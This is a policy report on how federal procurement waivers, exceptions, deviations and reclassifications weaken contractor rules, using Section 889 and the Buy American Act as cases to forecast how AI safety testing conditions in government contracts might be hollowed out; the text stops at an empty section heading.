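# Waivers of Federal Contractor Restrictions and What They Predict for AI Safety Conditions

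## What is a procurement waiver, and when does it hollow out a rule?

The United States government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services. In fiscal year 2023, the Department of Defense accounted for $456 billion of contracts and the other agencies for $303 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025). Congress and successive presidents have also used this spending to pursue other aims. For example, agencies must favour American-made goods, and a law called Section 889 bars them from buying certain Chinese telecommunications equipment.

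Most of these conditions can be waived. A procurement waiver is an official's decision not to enforce a rule that applies, either in one case or in a whole class of cases. Many waivers are routine. For example, a laboratory needs an instrument that no American company makes, someone writes a justification, and the purchase goes ahead. A rule is hollowed out when waivers and other departures remove so much of its coverage that it no longer changes what suppliers do, even though it formally remains in effect. This can happen when waivers accumulate, or when a few of them cover the purchases that led Congress to write the rule.

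An AI safety condition is a contract requirement that an AI supplier test its model, follow a safety framework or report incidents in order to sell to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed one in a May letter to President Trump. To win federal contracts, developers would have to complete a pre-deployment evaluation based on government methods and get approval to release the model. The group also wanted them to report security incidents, whether or not they had released the model. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already reviewing some models, but under voluntary agreements, according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). Lawfare noted that government spending can turn a voluntary framework into "a condition of doing business with the government". A waiver makes testing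 voluntary again for the supplier that receives it, and the agencies with the best claim to a waiver, in defence and intelligence, are also likely to want the most capable models. The group raised a related concern in its letter, that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order, and urged a statute with safeguards against "gaming and abuse".

### How a condition reaches a contractor

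A condition passes through several layers of law before it binds a company, and different people control each layer. Only Congress can amend a statute, but a president can add requirements by executive order, and the next president can drop them.

Much of the detail is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, the common rulebook for federal purchasing since 1984. The Department of Defense, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA, a central purchasing agency) usually amend it jointly, on behalf of a body called the FAR Council. They normally publish a proposed rule, give the public at least 30 days to comment, and allow at least 60 days between publication and the date a change takes effect. The process can take months or years. Officials can waive the notice and comment in "urgent and compelling circumstances", but the resulting rule is temporary until they take comments.

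The FAR binds agencies directly, but it binds companies only through the clauses in their contracts. It requires the contracting officer, who signs for the government, to insert certain clauses. If the officer leaves out a mandatory clause, the supplier may not be bound by it. Courts have sometimes read missing clauses into contracts, but under the leading case the clause must represent a "deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy", and a new AI testing clause would be unlikely to qualify. The Congressional Research Service explains that new clauses also generally apply only to contracts signed after the clauses take effect, so an AI safety condition adopted tomorrow would not change existing AI contracts unless the parties agreed to add it.

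Agencies can write their own clauses if these do not conflict with the FAR. GSA's draft AI clause would require contractors to disclose, within 30 days of award, the AI systems they use, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026).

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to agencies, works by memorandum. A memorandum affects suppliers only through what agencies then require of them, and OMB can withdraw it with another memorandum. For example, OMB (2022) required agencies to comply with federal guidance on secure software development. A later memorandum, M-26-05, ended that mandate, although agencies may still ask suppliers for some of the same security documents, as the law firm Wiley noted in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate*.

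How long a condition lasts therefore depends largely on the layer it is written into. Ross Nodurft, who runs a technology industry group, points out in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026) that executive orders can change when administrations change, while undoing a regulation takes another full rulemaking. But even the FAR is less settled than usual, because the FAR Council is rewriting all of it and had published eight of twelve proposed rules by 18 September 2026. Under one of these, described in Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), the council would periodically ask the public whether clauses not based on a statute or executive order should expire. An AI safety clause based only on the FAR would face that review.

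### One purchase, five ways through

A hypothetical rule bars agencies from buying any AI model until government evaluators have tested whether it can help carry out cyberattacks. A customs agency wants to buy a model called M to search shipping records, but M's developer has not submitted it for testing. Although the rule should block the purchase, the agency has at least five ways to go ahead.

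With a waiver, an official accepts that the rule covers M and signs a decision not to enforce it for this purchase. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) says that a waiver "immunizes" the company, whereas simply declining to pursue a violation leaves the company exposed if the agency changes its mind.

An exception is a case that the rule leaves out. If the rule covers only purchases above $10,000 and the agency buys a trial licence for $8,000, it doesn't need a waiver. Real rules mix exceptions with waivers. Carpenter and Murrill (2022), in *The Buy American Act and Other Federal Procurement Domestic Content Restrictions*, list as "exceptions" both purchases under a dollar threshold, which are exempt automatically, and purchases for which an agency finds that no adequate American product is available, which looks much more like a waiver. *Federal Contracting* (2023), a report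 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, uses "waivers" for both waivers and exceptions. Anyone comparing waiver counts across rules has to check what each count includes.

A deviation is an agency's authorised departure from the FAR. Suppose the testing requirement is in a FAR clause. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 1.4* (2026), leaving out a required clause counts as a deviation, and so does rewording one without authority. The agency head may approve a deviation for a single contract, and the contracting officer files the justification. A class deviation covers more than one contract, and most civilian agencies can delegate the power to approve one as far down as the head of a buying office. A deviation must be necessary to meet the agency's "specific needs and requirements", which is a loose standard. But an agency may not deviate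 where a law, executive order or regulation forbids it, so it should not be able to deviate from a testing requirement that Congress had written into statute.

Agencies often have innocent reasons for deviations. When a new contractor registration database worked poorly, the Department of Defense used a class deviation to let suppliers register by other means, then rescinded the deviation once the database worked properly.

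An extension gives the supplier more time to comply. The customs agency buys M now, the developer has until September to get it tested, and after that the rule applies in full. OMB's 2022 software memorandum distinguished extensions from waivers. Agencies could ask for extra time to comply, or for a waiver in "exceptional circumstances and for a limited duration", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Announces Requirements for Ensuring the Integrity of Software* (2022). An extension can look like a waiver from outside, particularly once an agency has renewed it a few times, but the developer still has to prepare for a test.

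Reclassification is the least visible way around the rule. The agency relabels M as "search software", or buys it as a component of a shipping-data service, and the rule on AI models no longer applies. Nobody has signed a waiver, and the file may contain nothing to suggest that a testing rule was ever relevant.

### Who may grant a waiver, and on what grounds

Most waiver provisions rest on one of five grounds. The examples below come from existing law, as set out by Barron and Rakoff, by Carpenter and Murrill, and in the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

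| Ground | What the official has to find | Who decides, for example |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Enforcing the rule would harm national security | The President, under the Toxic Substances Control Act; the Secretary of Defense, under the Endangered Species Act |
| Mission need | The agency could not do its work without the restricted product or supplier | The agency head, for a FAR deviation on the related ground of agency needs |
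| No available product | Nobody sells a compliant product in adequate quantity and quality | The head of the contracting agency, under the Buy American Act |
| Unreasonable cost | The compliant product costs too much | The contracting officer, under the Buy American Act |
| Public interest | Enforcing the rule would go against the public interest | The procuring agency, under the Buy American Act |

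The officer running the purchase makes decisions about price, while some national-security waivers need a cabinet secretary or the President. Requiring a senior official's approval limits the number of waivers, since a busy secretary will not sign hundreds, but it does less to ensure that each one is justified. An outsider can look up whether a cheaper product exists, but only a few people with clearances can judge whether enforcing a testing rule would damage an intelligence operation, and they may well work for the agency that wants the model. Courts may be unable to step in, because their power to review such a decision depends on how Congress worded the provision. Barron and Rakoff cite cases that went each way.

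Rules include waivers partly because nobody can foresee every case. Congress probably did not mean a law on endangered species to override national defence, but it could hardly list every occasion when the two might conflict. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an official body that advises agencies on procedure, adds emergencies and cases where a general rule fits poorly.

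Barron and Rakoff go further and argue that waivers can help strict rules pass, because Congress will enact requirements that it would never accept if they were irreversible. If that holds for AI, the realistic alternative to a safety condition with a waiver may be no condition at all. They concede that a legislature can also claim credit for a rule while giving an agency the power to nullify it, and that some legislators may vote for a rule because they expect it never to take effect.

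Their article separates "little waiver", a limited power to deal with unusual cases, from "big waiver", a power to set aside the heart of a statute. Their leading example of big waiver comes from the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2002 schools law. When they wrote, the Department of Education was using waivers to replace the law's core requirements. The distinction is useful but fits AI purchasing awkwardly. A national-security waiver for a handful of contracts is little by their standard, yet it sets aside the heart of the rule if those contracts buy the few models the rule was meant to address.

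### Measuring how much of a rule is left

A rule has become hollow if it no longer causes suppliers to test or report anything. Direct evidence of this is scarce, so researchers usually measure how much of the rule's coverage has been lost. They can measure the loss in contracts, money, time or risk, and the results can be very different.

Suppose the invented testing rule covers 100 contracts worth $10 billion. Agencies waive it for four contracts, which are worth $6 billion in total and buy the most capable models on the market. The waiver rate is 4% by number of contracts, which makes the rule sound healthy, with few exceptions, but it is 60% by value. Both figures are correct, and an agency defending its record will naturally quote the lower one. If agencies had instead waived the rule for 40 contracts worth $10 million each, the rate would be 40% by number and 4% by value.

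The rate by value also depends on how long the waivers last. If every contract runs for three years with even spending, and the four waivers end after six months, only a sixth of the $6 billion is spent under a waiver, and the rate falls from 60% to 10%. If officials keep renewing the waivers until the contracts end, the rate stays at 60%. But even a six-month waiver could cover most of the period in which anyone uses M, because developers replace their best models quickly.

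The share of risk that the waivers exempt from the rule is the measure closest to the rule's purpose, and by far the hardest to estimate. If each of the 96 ordinary contracts gets one point for the harm an untested model might do, and each of the four large ones gets 50, the waivers let through 200 of 296 points, or 68%. If the large ones get five points each, the share is 20 of 116, or 17%. The result depends on a guess about how much more dangerous the top models are, and the skipped tests would have helped to establish that.

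Counting by contract can also mislead because developers sell the same model under many contracts. If M's developer also supplies M under one of the 96 contracts that agencies did not waive, it has to get M tested anyway, and the waiver adds very little risk. But the condition gives the developer no reason to test M if all its federal sales are under waivers. For AI, it probably makes more sense to count untested models than waived contracts. An agency can also reduce the risk by attaching terms to the waiver, such as requiring that the agency test M itself or keep it off sensitive networks.

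Expecting a waiver can change a company's behavior before anyone signs one. A developer that believes the Pentagon cannot manage without its model has little reason to spend money on compliance. A small firm with many competitors can't count on a waiver, so it will comply. The rule then still changes what most suppliers do, and would pass a test based on the number of compliant companies, but it fails to affect the frontier developers.

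Records rarely allow even the simplest of these calculations. GAO found that 17 agencies had reported 745 waivers of Buy American and similar rules on a public website by June 2023. The total may include duplicates, and it leaves out waivers for unreasonable cost, which agencies had no way to enter. It also comes without a count of the purchases the rules covered. A waiver count would not normally include deviations or reclassifications, so a rule with no recorded waivers could still be hollowed out.

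As a rough guide, ACUS says an agency that has approved a large number of similar waivers should consider revising the rule. It also recommends that agencies announce how long each waiver lasts and, where they can, publish a written explanation. People outside the agency need the duration to work out how much of a contract ran under a waiver, and they have little basis for judging the risk the agency accepted unless it explains its decision.

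## How often has the Section 889 ban on Chinese telecommunications equipment been waived?

The public record shows national-security waivers of Section 889 for the Department of Defense, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the State Department. The Defense Department's waiver covered low-risk goods and services for about two years and then ended. USAID's was set to end in 2028. Agency heads could also grant smaller waivers until August 2022, but nobody outside government knows how many they granted because there is no public register.

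### A ban on buying and a ban on using

Congress put Section 889 in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It targets five Chinese makers of telecommunications and video surveillance equipment (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua) and their subsidiaries and affiliates. The Secretary of Defense can add other companies that the Secretary reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government. The main worry is espionage, because Chinese law requires these companies to cooperate with China's intelligence services, according to the interim rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020).

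Part A of the ban took effect on 13 August 2019. It stops agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on the five companies' products as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology, so an agency can't buy Huawei routers or a security system built around Hikvision cameras. Part A still applies, and the Department of Defense carried it over into *Part 240—Information Security and Supply Chain Security* (2026) of its rewritten purchasing rules.

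Part B followed a year later and is much broader. It stops agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with any company that uses such equipment, even if the company never uses it for government work. Mayer Brown's *Expired* (2022) gives the example of a contractor whose office in Thailand runs on Huawei equipment. No federal agency may sign a contract with that company, whatever it sells, even if its American offices use no such equipment.

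Part B has few exceptions and applies even to the smallest purchases and to ordinary commercial products. The statute exempts services that connect to someone else's network, such as roaming, but the FAR Council read this exception as covering only services that an agency buys. A contractor whose own internet provider routes traffic through Huawei equipment therefore needs a waiver. A second exception covers equipment that can neither route user data nor let anyone view it.

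Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told a House committee in 2020 that a firm six or seven levels down the supply chain "could have one camera in a parking lot" and so disqualify a major defence contractor (Defense News, *Pentagon wins brief waiver from government's Huawei ban*, 2020). The interim rule issued that July was milder on this point, because Part B applies only to the company that signs the contract with the government, although Part A also applies to its subcontractors.

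The FAR Council estimated that the ban would cost contractors at least $12 billion in the first year. About $11 billion of that was for paperwork, assuming that about 103,000 companies would each spend three hours on a declaration for each of 378 awards a year. The council conceded "substantial uncertainty" and planned to let companies file one declaration a year instead of one per award.

### Who could waive the ban, and until when

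Section 889 created two waiver powers. Subsection (d)(1) gave one to agency heads, who could grant companies one-time waivers case by case. The process began when a bidder declared that it used banned equipment. The contracting officer then decided whether the agency needed a waiver to make the award. If so, the bidder had to supply a "compelling justification" for needing more time, a full inventory of the banned equipment in its supply chain, and a plan for phasing it out.

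The agency also had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and confirm that the office had no information suggesting a material increase in risk to national security. It had to notify that office and the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, 15 days before granting the waiver. Within 30 days after granting it, the agency had to send Congress the inventory, the phase-out plan and a statement that, to its knowledge, the waiver did not materially increase the risk. In an emergency, the agency could skip the consultation and advance notice and report afterwards.

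The FAR Council expected a waiver to take at least a few weeks. It pointed out that an agency that couldn't wait could give the contract to a bidder that didn't need a waiver. Where such a bidder exists, slow waivers strengthen the ban, because a company that keeps its Huawei equipment risks losing the contract to a competitor.

Agency heads' waivers had to end by 13 August 2021 for Part A and by 13 August 2022 for Part B, according to the *Industry Focused Section 889 Flyer* (2020) for contractors. GSA later told its buying staff that the waiver authority had expired.

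The other power, in subsection (d)(2), belongs to the DNI and has almost no conditions. The DNI may grant a waiver after finding that it is in the national security interests of the United States. Judge Silfen of the Court of Federal Claims compared the two powers in *The QED Group LLC v. The United States* (2025). A DNI waiver needs no phase-out plan, is not limited to a one-time grant, and has no statutory expiry date. The FAR only repeats the statute's sentence on DNI waivers.

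Congress attached detailed safeguards to the temporary waiver power but almost none to the permanent one in (d)(2). The main check on the (d)(2) power is that an agency cannot use it alone. The agency has to persuade an official who does not run its purchasing and whose job includes guarding against Chinese espionage.

### The Pentagon's two-year waiver

Officials tried to delay Part B well before it took effect. On 4 June 2019 the acting director of OMB sent Congress draft legislation to postpone it, according to Crowell's *Administration Seeks Delay in Extending Government Procurement Ban* (2019). Trade associations later asked for more time, citing the pandemic, and the National Defense Industrial Association wanted a full year. Congress had not agreed to a delay when the FAR Council published the interim rule on 14 July 2020, which left contractors a month to prepare.

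On 12 August 2020, the day before Part B took effect, DNI John Ratcliffe granted the Pentagon a temporary waiver until 30 September. Lord had asked for a broader waiver. Ratcliffe wanted to study that request before deciding, and asked her for more information on the added risks, ways to reduce them, and a plan to find alternatives to the banned companies.

Defense News, which obtained the memorandum, quoted Ratcliffe as reasoning that the Pentagon's duty to provide military forces is critical to national security, so buying goods and services for that duty is "also in the national security interests of the United States". This argument treats mission need as grounds for a national-security waiver, so it would cover nearly anything the Pentagon buys, including an untested AI model.

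Lord said publicly that the waiver would help the Pentagon finish its end-of-year buying before funds expired, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Extends Deadline for Contractors' Ban on Chinese Equipment* (2020). The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September, the same day as the original waiver. Lord also said the waiver would give contractors time to study the rule, and Defense One paraphrased her as saying that the Pentagon was not seeking further waivers "at this time". Although it was legally a waiver, it was closer to an extension as Lord described it.

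On 29 September Ratcliffe signed a second memorandum extending the waiver for two years. A Pentagon spokeswoman told the trade publication Inside Defense that the scope had not changed and that, to the department's knowledge, it was not seeking waivers for other categories of purchase. The waiver expired on 30 September 2022, about seven weeks after the agency heads' own waiver power had lapsed.

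#### What the waiver covered

Accounts of the waiver's scope differ. *A Temporary Reprieve From Section 889*, an early note by the law firm Taft, described the whole rule as delayed until 30 September. In August 2020 Lord said the waiver covered low-risk items such as food, clothing, maintenance services and non-electronic construction materials, and ruled out major weapons systems and any support for them. The department's spokeswoman likewise spoke of "low risk, high volume items" in FedScoop's *DOD gets temporary waiver from Chinese tech ban*. But in September Lord told a conference that the waiver was for "noncritical weapons systems", according to ExecutiveGov's *Ellen Lord* (2020), and this phrase suggests that it covered some weapons.

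The September memorandum mostly settles the matter. According to the passage Mayer Brown quotes, it let the Pentagon continue purchases under "specified Product Service Codes" deemed low risk. Agencies use these codes to classify what they buy, so the waiver covered only purchases under the listed codes. The phrase "noncritical weapons systems" was probably imprecise.

The waiver's scope in the first seven weeks is less clear. Lange and Petrov (2020), two procurement lawyers, described Lord's request as covering supplies, equipment, services, food, clothing, transportation, care and support for the Pentagon's mission, which leaves out very little. PilieroMazza (2020), a law firm, noted that the department "later clarified" that the waiver did not cover every purchase. But the firm also reported, in *DOD Extends Section 889 Waiver to September 30, 2022* (2020), that the second memorandum changed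 only the end date. If that is right, the August waiver already had the same limits, and the department only explained them later.

Contractors had trouble finding this out. In late October, a month after Ratcliffe signed the second memorandum, AGC's *Impact on Construction Unclear* (2020) described it as "recently unclassified". PilieroMazza found no public guidance on which products counted as low-risk, and warned that contractors might still have to comply if their contracts included the Section 889 clauses. Foley's *DoD Granted Temporary Waiver on Phase 2 of Federal Contracting Ban* suggested checking which version of the clauses a solicitation contained. If it had the version from before August 2020, the agency had probably decided that the waiver applied.

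### USAID and the State Department

PilieroMazza also wrongly told clients that no agency except the Pentagon had received a waiver. On 30 September 2020, USAID (2020) told its partners that it already had one for internet and phone services, and that this waiver too would now run until 30 September 2022. Even a specialist law firm following the subject closely could miss another agency's waiver.

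USAID had a stronger practical case for a waiver than the Pentagon. It pays organisations to work in poor countries, where the local phone company may well use Huawei equipment. These organisations can replace their own routers, but they can't control what the phone company uses. According to InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations, USAID estimated that nearly 70% of its missions relied on providers with banned technology, including those in Egypt, Indonesia and Uganda.

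Agencies also had a legal reason to go to the DNI: agency heads could waive the ban only for contracts, and much of the aid work ran on grants. Agencies therefore needed a blanket DNI waiver that they could pass on to the groups they funded, according to Devex's *Section 889 US Chinese telecoms clause causing chaos for NGOs*.

Under USAID's waiver, contractors still had to declare their use of banned equipment, and to supply an inventory and request a waiver if no existing one covered them. In its October answers to partners' questions, USAID (2020) repeated that the waiver did not change the FAR's disclosure requirements.

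In the September notice, USAID said that after 30 September 2022 it "will not enter into any contracts with contractors using covered technology". But a year later, in 2021, it told its partners that it had a modified DNI waiver, valid through 2028, for places where no compliant telecommunications provider existed. The new waiver was narrower, since a contractor with a compliant alternative could not rely on it, but its end date was six years later.

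Less is known about the State Department's waiver. Devex reported that it ran until September 2022 and differed in scope from USAID's. Cynthia Smith of Humentum, a membership body for development organisations, later told members that the department was requesting a six-year extension, which would also have taken it to 2028. It is unclear whether the DNI agreed. In the QED case in early 2025, the government's lawyers could say only that State had "possibly" had a waiver.

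That case also changed what a DNI waiver does for a company. QED, which trades as Q2 Impact, had a USAID contract in Egypt, where no provider complied with Section 889, so USAID applied its waiver. Q2 Impact then bid for a place on a large government-wide contract run by GSA. It disclosed its use of banned equipment in Egypt and said it used none elsewhere. GSA rejected the bid without scoring it because it believed each agency needs its own waiver. GAO agreed with GSA, but Silfen rejected that interpretation.

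Silfen reasoned that because the DNI had already found this use to be in the national interest, the use could not bar the company from other agencies' contracts. Q2 Impact would need a new waiver to use banned equipment for anything else. An agency with sensitive work may still refuse such companies if its solicitation says so. The ruling is sensible for a firm that cannot avoid the Egyptian phone network, but it also means that one agency can determine, through its waiver, whom other agencies may hire unless they act to prevent it.

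### The Pentagon's 2024 request

The Pentagon still had difficulties abroad after the Defense waiver ended. *Even the Pentagon can't completely freeze Huawei out of its operations* (Flatley, 2024) reports that the department was again asking Congress for relief in 2024, as it had since the law passed. Officials argued that Huawei was so entrenched in some countries that the military could not avoid suppliers that used it, and that strict compliance would disrupt purchases of medical supplies, drugs, clothing and other logistical support. In an analysis released in April 2024, the Pentagon said that waiver authority would enable "vital resupply missions" in the Indo-Pacific, Europe and Africa.

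A spokesman said the waiver would allow purchases that furthered US national security interests and would not extend to the intelligence agencies. The DNI could already waive the ban for national security reasons, so the Pentagon seems to have wanted that power for itself. Flatley's account does not explain why the Pentagon didn't ask the DNI for another waiver.

Outside observers disagreed about how hard the department had tried. Brennan Grignon, a former Defense official, said there were places where "you literally cannot get away from Huawei". Clyde Prestowitz of the Economic Strategy Institute had some sympathy but called Pentagon officials "lazy", because a buyer that large could push foreign suppliers to switch. Both could be right, since a catering company that wants a Pentagon contract can change its cameras but not rebuild the national phone network.

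By July 2024 the House and Senate armed services committees had declined to include the waiver in the next year's defence act. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, accepted that waivers might be necessary "in limited contexts" but would not say when Congress might allow one. In March 2025 Silfen still described the DNI as the only official who could waive the ban.

### How much of the rule did the waivers remove?

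The government's lawyers told the court in early 2025 that they knew of only three DNI waivers, including the doubtful one at State. Counting decisions instead of waivers gives a higher number. The DNI made two decisions for the Pentagon and at least three for USAID, for a total of at least six if State received one. Each decision could cover thousands of purchases.

Less is publicly known about the agency-head waivers. Congress should have received an inventory and a phase-out plan for each one, but the rule did not require agencies to publish them. The FAR Council wrote in 2020 that no data existed on how many companies would get waivers of either kind. A count of waivers would also exclude GSA's FAR deviation, which dropped the Part A declaration for low- and medium-risk orders under some GSA contracts.

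Evidence on compliance is mostly indirect. Companies declare whether they use banned equipment after a "reasonable inquiry", which need not include an audit. If they find some later, they have one business day to report it. The FAR Council guessed that 5% of contractors would file such reports. A company can lose its contract for a false declaration, and the Q2 Impact case shows that it could also lose one for an honest declaration, at least until the court stepped in. But a company that never checks who made its cameras may declare in good faith that it uses no banned equipment.

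Two of the four measures of lost coverage, the shares of contracts and of money, can only be estimated within rough bounds. The Pentagon described the waived items as "high volume", so its waiver could have covered a large share of its contracts. Defense accounted for about 60% of federal contract spending in fiscal year 2023. If its share was similar from 2020 to 2022, the waiver covered at most about 60% of that spending. The true figure must be well below that, because the waiver excluded major weapons and their support.

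The waiver probably had even less effect on suppliers. Part B applies to a company's whole business, and law firms advised that work for other agencies was still covered by the ban. A food company that sold to both the Army and a civilian agency therefore had reason to remove its Huawei equipment anyway. The waiver mainly helped companies whose only federal customer was the Pentagon and whose products were all on the list. In October 2020 the National Defense Industrial Association complained that the waiver left "most of our members" to deal with the rule. The association had reason to exaggerate, but it kept lobbying for a suspension, which suggests that the waiver had not solved its members' problem.

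The length of the waivers is easier to measure. The Pentagon's waiver covered the listed products from the day Part B took effect until 30 September 2022, which is about a third of the time between Part B's start and late 2026. The USAID waivers would postpone the ban by about eight years for aid contractors in countries with no compliant network.

The Pentagon's approach looks weakest in how it assessed risk. It sorted purchases by what the government was buying, but the danger that Part B addresses comes from the equipment the supplier uses. For example, a food supplier's delivery records may show where troops are and roughly how many. Product codes are at least easy to apply, and excluding major weapons from the waiver kept the most sensitive work under the ban. The DNI did not publish the analysis needed to judge whether the listed purchases were really low-risk.

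The Pentagon's waiver exempted a broad set of defence purchases from Part B for two years when Congress had said the rule should apply. The statute did not require a phase-out plan in return. Ratcliffe did ask for a plan to find alternatives, but there is no public sign of what came of it. The Pentagon went back to Congress in 2024, which suggests that it had not solved its problem overseas in those two years.

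The waiver is better read as a transition that ended on time. It had a fixed end date and excluded the most sensitive purchases, and the government knew of no Pentagon waiver after it expired. The DNI could lawfully have renewed it without limit. Two years was enough for most suppliers to replace some cameras and routers. The unsolved cases are suppliers that depend on foreign networks they don't control, and more time does little for them unless someone builds another network.

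## How often are Buy American rules waived, and what do the figures leave out?

Agencies depart from Buy American rules tens of thousands of times a year, but foreign products made up only about 4% of their fiscal year 2017 spending on the kinds of goods the Buy American Act can cover. Less than a tenth of that foreign spending relied on the grounds people usually associate with waivers, such as high prices or the lack of an American supplier. The rest relied on broad exceptions or on standing waivers for whole countries, and neither appeared on the government's public waiver website when auditors checked it in 2023.

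### A price advantage for American goods

Congress passed the Buy American Act in 1933 to protect jobs during the Depression. It gives American goods a price advantage without banning foreign ones. It covers goods, including construction materials, but not services. Whether a product counts as domestic depends on where it is made, not on who sells it. GAO's *Buy American Act* (2018), an audit of how agencies apply the law, gives the example of a Finnish company whose products count as domestic because it makes them in the United States.

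To count as domestic, a manufactured product normally has to be made in the United States, and American parts have to account for more than a set share of the total cost of its parts. That share was 50% at the time of the 2018 audit. Carpenter and Murrill describe a 2022 rule that raised it to 60% that October and scheduled increases to 65% in 2024 and 75% in 2029. For products made mainly of iron or steel, the share is 95%.

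Most off-the-shelf commercial goods are exempt from the parts test. A desk lamp assembled in Ohio from imported parts can therefore qualify as American if the assembly counts as "manufacturing". Neither the Act nor the FAR defines that word, and courts and appeal boards have sometimes applied conflicting standards.

Agencies apply the price advantage by raising the foreign bid on paper. A civilian agency adds 20% to the foreign bid if the lowest American bidder is a large company and 30% if it is a small one. The Defense Department adds 50%. Suppose a foreign supplier bids $100,000 and a large American company bids $125,000. A civilian agency compares $120,000 with $125,000, finds the American price unreasonable, and may buy the foreign product for the original $100,000. The Defense Department compares $150,000 with $125,000 and buys American. In 2018 the civilian rates were only 6% and 12%,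 so foreign bidders could win with a smaller price difference.

Agencies can also waive the preference in the public interest or for non-availability. For some goods, such as coffee and bauxite, the FAR contains a standing finding that American supply is inadequate. For other goods, the head of the buying office or a delegate may have to make that finding. But if the agency advertises an open competition and no one offers an American product, it may not need a written finding.

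Other purchases are automatically exempt from the preference. The main exceptions are goods for use outside the United States, purchases at or below a threshold (typically $10,000), goods for resale in military commissaries, and commercial information technology.

The Made in America Office's *Impact of Free Trade Agreements* notes that Congress added the commercial technology exception through an appropriations act. The exception covers computers, software and other technology of a type that companies sell or license to the general public, and the FAR does not require a finding to use it. An AI model that its developer also sells to businesses would very probably qualify. An AI safety condition with the same exception would leave out most frontier models, and agencies would have no waivers to report for them.

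### Standing waivers for whole countries

The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 lets the President waive the Buy American preference for goods from countries that open their own government purchasing to American companies, and from some poorer countries. The US Trade Representative exercises this power. In 2018 the trade agreements covered about 60 countries, most of them members of the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement.

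The waiver applies only to purchases above a threshold, which the Trade Representative revises every two years. For most goods under the WTO agreement, it was $183,000 in 2022 and 2023. American suppliers get a price advantage on purchases below the threshold. Above it, eligible products from many countries, including Japan and Germany, compete with American ones on equal terms, and agencies generally may not buy from countries outside the agreements at all. American suppliers still get the price advantage on some large contracts, including weapons purchases and contracts reserved for small businesses.

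The Defense Department has a second set of standing waivers with no dollar threshold. It signs agreements with allied governments in which each side drops its "buy national" rules for the other, and it considers these agreements to be in the public interest. They covered 27 countries in 2018 and 28 by December 2024, according to GAO. A contracting officer buying from one of these countries needs no higher approval.

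### What agencies bought in fiscal year 2017

Senator Chris Murphy, a longtime critic of Buy American waivers, asked GAO for the 2018 audit. The auditors analysed a year of entries in the federal procurement database and read the files for 38 contracts at the four departments that spent the most on goods: Defense, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, and Veterans Affairs.

Agencies committed $508 billion to contracts that year, including about $196 billion for goods that the Act might cover. Foreign products accounted for $7.8 billion. The foreign share had ranged from about 3% to 8% over the previous four years. The table breaks down the $7.8 billion by the legal route that agencies recorded. The amounts come from GAO, and the percentages are calculated from them.

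| Route | Amount | Share of foreign goods | Share of the $196 billion | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use outside the United States | $3.7 billion | 47% | 1.9% | No special approval |
| Defence partner countries | $2.9 billion | 37% | 1.5% | The Defense Department, for each country |
| Trade agreements | $550 million | 7% | 0.3% | The Trade Representative, for each country |
| The FAR's five listed exceptions | Over $700 million | 9% | 0.4% | From the contracting officer to the agency head, but nobody for commercial technology or resale |

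The last row combines waivers for non-availability, unreasonable cost and public interest (excluding those for defence partners) with the exceptions for commercial technology and resale, so the individually justified waivers came to less than the row's total.

Someone defending the system could quote several low percentages. *How Agencies 'Buy Foreign' Under The Buy American Act* (Ettinger, Nibley and colleagues, 2019) puts foreign goods at about 1.5% of all contract spending. That total includes services, which the Act does not cover, and foreign goods were 4% of the $196 billion spent on goods. Leaving out foreign goods bought for use abroad, which the Act also does not cover, lowers the figure to roughly 2%, although the denominator still includes American goods shipped overseas. Counting only foreign goods bought under the FAR's five exceptions gives 0.4%.

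The same table also shows that 91% of foreign spending was not subject to the case-by-case tests. The waiver rate can be low even when exceptions are wide, because an agency that is already free to buy a foreign product has no reason to request a waiver. For example, Veterans Affairs had to establish that no American product was available when it spent $71,000 on Canadian medical imaging equipment. The Defense Department could have bought similar equipment under its standing waiver for Canada.

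The trade agreement waiver clearly opens far more federal purchases to foreign competition than foreign suppliers win. The WTO agreement covers more than $280 billion of federal purchasing a year, according to a White House memorandum described in *Trump Signs Memo on Canadian Goods in Federal Procurement* (Edwards, 2026). In 2017 agencies recorded $550 million of foreign goods under all trade agreements combined, about 0.2% of that amount. The comparison is rough because the figures are nine years apart, the larger one probably includes services, and the defence waivers overlap with the trade agreements for all but two countries.

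None of these percentages shows how many foreign goods agencies would have bought without the Act. American companies would win many of these contracts anyway, especially for military equipment. The ideal denominator would be the number of purchases in which a foreign bid would have won without the Act, but the procurement database does not record this.

#### Why the Defense Department dominates

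The Defense Department bought more than 80% of the foreign goods, worth about $6.4 billion. Nearly all of its purchases were either for use abroad or from partner countries. Afghanistan and the United Arab Emirates were among the government's six largest sources of foreign goods, which suggests that much of the money paid for local supplies for American forces.

The department has its own rule favouring American goods for overseas use, but it exempts petroleum, so Ettinger and colleagues infer that fuel and other exempt products made up most of these purchases. Shipping American fuel to Afghanistan to protect American jobs would make little sense, so this exception, though the largest by value, probably did less damage to the Act's purpose than its size suggests.

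However, use abroad can be a flexible category. Health and Human Services committed $44.7 million that year to Ebola vaccines made in the Netherlands and recorded them as for use outside the United States because it stored them mainly overseas. That may well have been the right decision for an Ebola vaccine, but an agency that can choose where to store a product has some control over whether the Act applies.

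#### Errors in the records

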